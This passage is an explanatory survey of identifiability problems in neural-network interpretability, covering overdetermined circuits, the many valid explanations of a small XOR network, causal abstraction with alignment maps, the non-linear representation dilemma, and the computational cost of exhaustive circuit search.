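A standard faithfulness test measures only how the network responds to ordinary inputs. On that test, A alone, B alone, and the two together all score perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit does not settle which is right, because A alone and B alone are equally small. No other general preference for simple explanations would settle it either, since the two components are interchangeable. The test supports only the conclusion that either path is enough to produce the behaviour.

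The interventions in the last two columns rule out every explanation except the circuit with both components, which predicts all the results. Adding queries can never make an imperfect explanation perfect, so as long as at least one explanation is perfect, more queries can shorten the list but not lengthen it. The interventions to add are easy to identify in this example, but in a large network whose backup paths operate only on some prompts, nobody knows in advance which ones are needed.

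*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions as the main remedy. It distinguishes this from underspecification, in which many explanations fit the same recorded activations. Underspecification mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and the main remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

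*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) shows how large the problem can be. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Because the network was tiny, they were able to list all the candidate explanations.

A search of the network for circuits that computed XOR perfectly found 85. These circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations as combinations of logical operations that matched their activations, or about 536 per circuit. A second search started from algorithms that compute XOR and found 159 perfect alignments between their steps and places in the network.

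Some of these explanations may differ only trivially. For example, someone could describe a neuron as signalling "both inputs are true" when it is on, or "at least one input is false" when it is off. The circuit test was also easy to pass, because XOR has only four possible inputs. Further interventions would presumably rule out many of the 85 circuits, as they did in the example with two paths. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed intervention tests.

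When Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network and trained it on other logical operations, the number of explanations grew with the network's size. They tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components, so the true numbers are higher.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Its basic requirement is that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a very simple case, in which the algorithm has only an input, an output and a switch that represents the ablated part.

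The usual test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that the researcher performs on the network and the algorithm in parallel. Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match, and "no" otherwise. A plausible algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In a base input, both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In a second input, the left pair does not match. The researcher copies the algorithm's result for the left pair from the second input into the base run, which changes the answer to "no". The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold this result from the network's run on the second input into its run on the base input. If the network's answer also changes to "no", the network and algorithm agree on this test. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which they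 agree.

Networks rarely store a variable in a neat group of neurons, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map $\phi$, which must be reversible. They swap some of the transformed coordinates and then transform the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m\odot\phi(h_{\text{source}}) + (1-m)\odot\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over misleading directions, learns such a map, restricted to rotations and reflections.

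The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction on the map, any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms. The proof assumes some fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to produce every possible output if given the right activation. The network must also be large enough for its parts to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

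A sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can send each mixture of two inputs to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

This proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. So Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks and tested them on examples held back from training. For the task with two pairs, their most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. In trained networks, the accuracy of linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer for two of the three algorithms, which might suggest that the relevant variables sit earlier in the network. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. But accuracy stayed near 50% for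 the third algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough.

They then turned to sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models fail at the task even after full training. The maps succeed on the randomly initialised models for the same reason that probes do.

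Linear maps were much more discriminating. For the 410-million-parameter model, they aligned almost perfectly only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This is a good reason to use linear maps in practice, especially if researchers also report the same map's accuracy on random networks. But it assumes that the model stores the relevant variables linearly, and other researchers have found some variables that are not stored that way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers who study probes have argued over the same question for years without settling it.

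### The cost of testing everything

The number of possible attention-head ablations in GPT-2 small grows quickly with the number of heads ablated together. This makes it hard to perform every intervention, even if each one would help shorten the list of explanations.

| Heads removed together | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 144 |
| Two | 10,296 |
| Three | 487,344 |
| Any number | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

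Testing every pair or triple of heads is easy in a model this small, but testing every subset would take about 50 million times the age of the universe, even at a billion billion subsets per second. The table also assumes one type of ablation and one prompt, and it leaves out MLPs and the connections between heads. Features are harder to test exhaustively, since a dictionary of 16 million has about 128 trillion pairs.

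A search with many possible answers is not always hard. An algorithm can find the shortest route between two towns, for example, without checking every route. There is reason to doubt that a similar shortcut exists for finding a smallest circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham as showing that this search is intractable, and gives this as the reason researchers use approximations. Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons and found that many are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough. Certain more modest searches are feasible.

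A related result helps explain where the difficulty comes from. It concerns finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a network's answer, whatever values the other features take. Checking one proposed set already means ruling out every combination of the other features that might change the answer, and finding the smallest set also means searching through the possible sets. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that for multilayer perceptrons this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that contains all of NP and is probably larger. The same problem is easy for a network with only one layer.

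These worst-case results imply that no efficient method will work for every network unless P equals NP, but trained networks may be easier to analyze. Researchers can also run well-chosen tests instead of every possible one. Wang and colleagues did this when they searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete. Such a search can prove an explanation wrong, but if it finds nothing, a counterexample may still exist among the untested sets.

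### One true algorithm or a useful model

Researchers disagree about how much this matters because they want different things from an explanation. On the realist view, a trained network carries out a particular algorithm, and interpretability aims to discover it. The microprocessor makes this view attractive because its engineers can say how it adds two numbers, and a different account would be wrong however well it fitted the lesion data.

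A realist can accept more than one correct description of the same system. Transistors, logic gates and instructions all describe a chip accurately at different levels of detail. Hu and colleagues expect something similar in neural networks, where the stable part of an explanation may lie at a more abstract level than the components researchers began with. But a realist cannot accept two incompatible descriptions at the same level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists therefore have the strongest reason to care about identifiability. Even if there is one true algorithm, nobody can claim to have found it while the evidence fits several.

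The paper itself takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model that helps people predict and control the network. On this view, there is no single correct explanation, because different purposes require different queries. But once researchers have fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, how well each explanation does is objective. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers this position as a reply to its own results. If all 85 circuits predict the network's answers, someone who wants only those predictions can use any of them.

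Even on the pragmatic view, control can require nearly as much knowledge as a realist would demand. Suppose the network with two paths outputs a harmful answer. The circuit that contains only A predicts every ordinary output, but a developer who relied on it and disabled A would find that the model still gave the harmful answer through B. The incomplete explanation is good enough for monitoring the output, but to remove the behaviour, the developer needs to know about every path that can produce it, including any that become active only on prompts nobody has tested.
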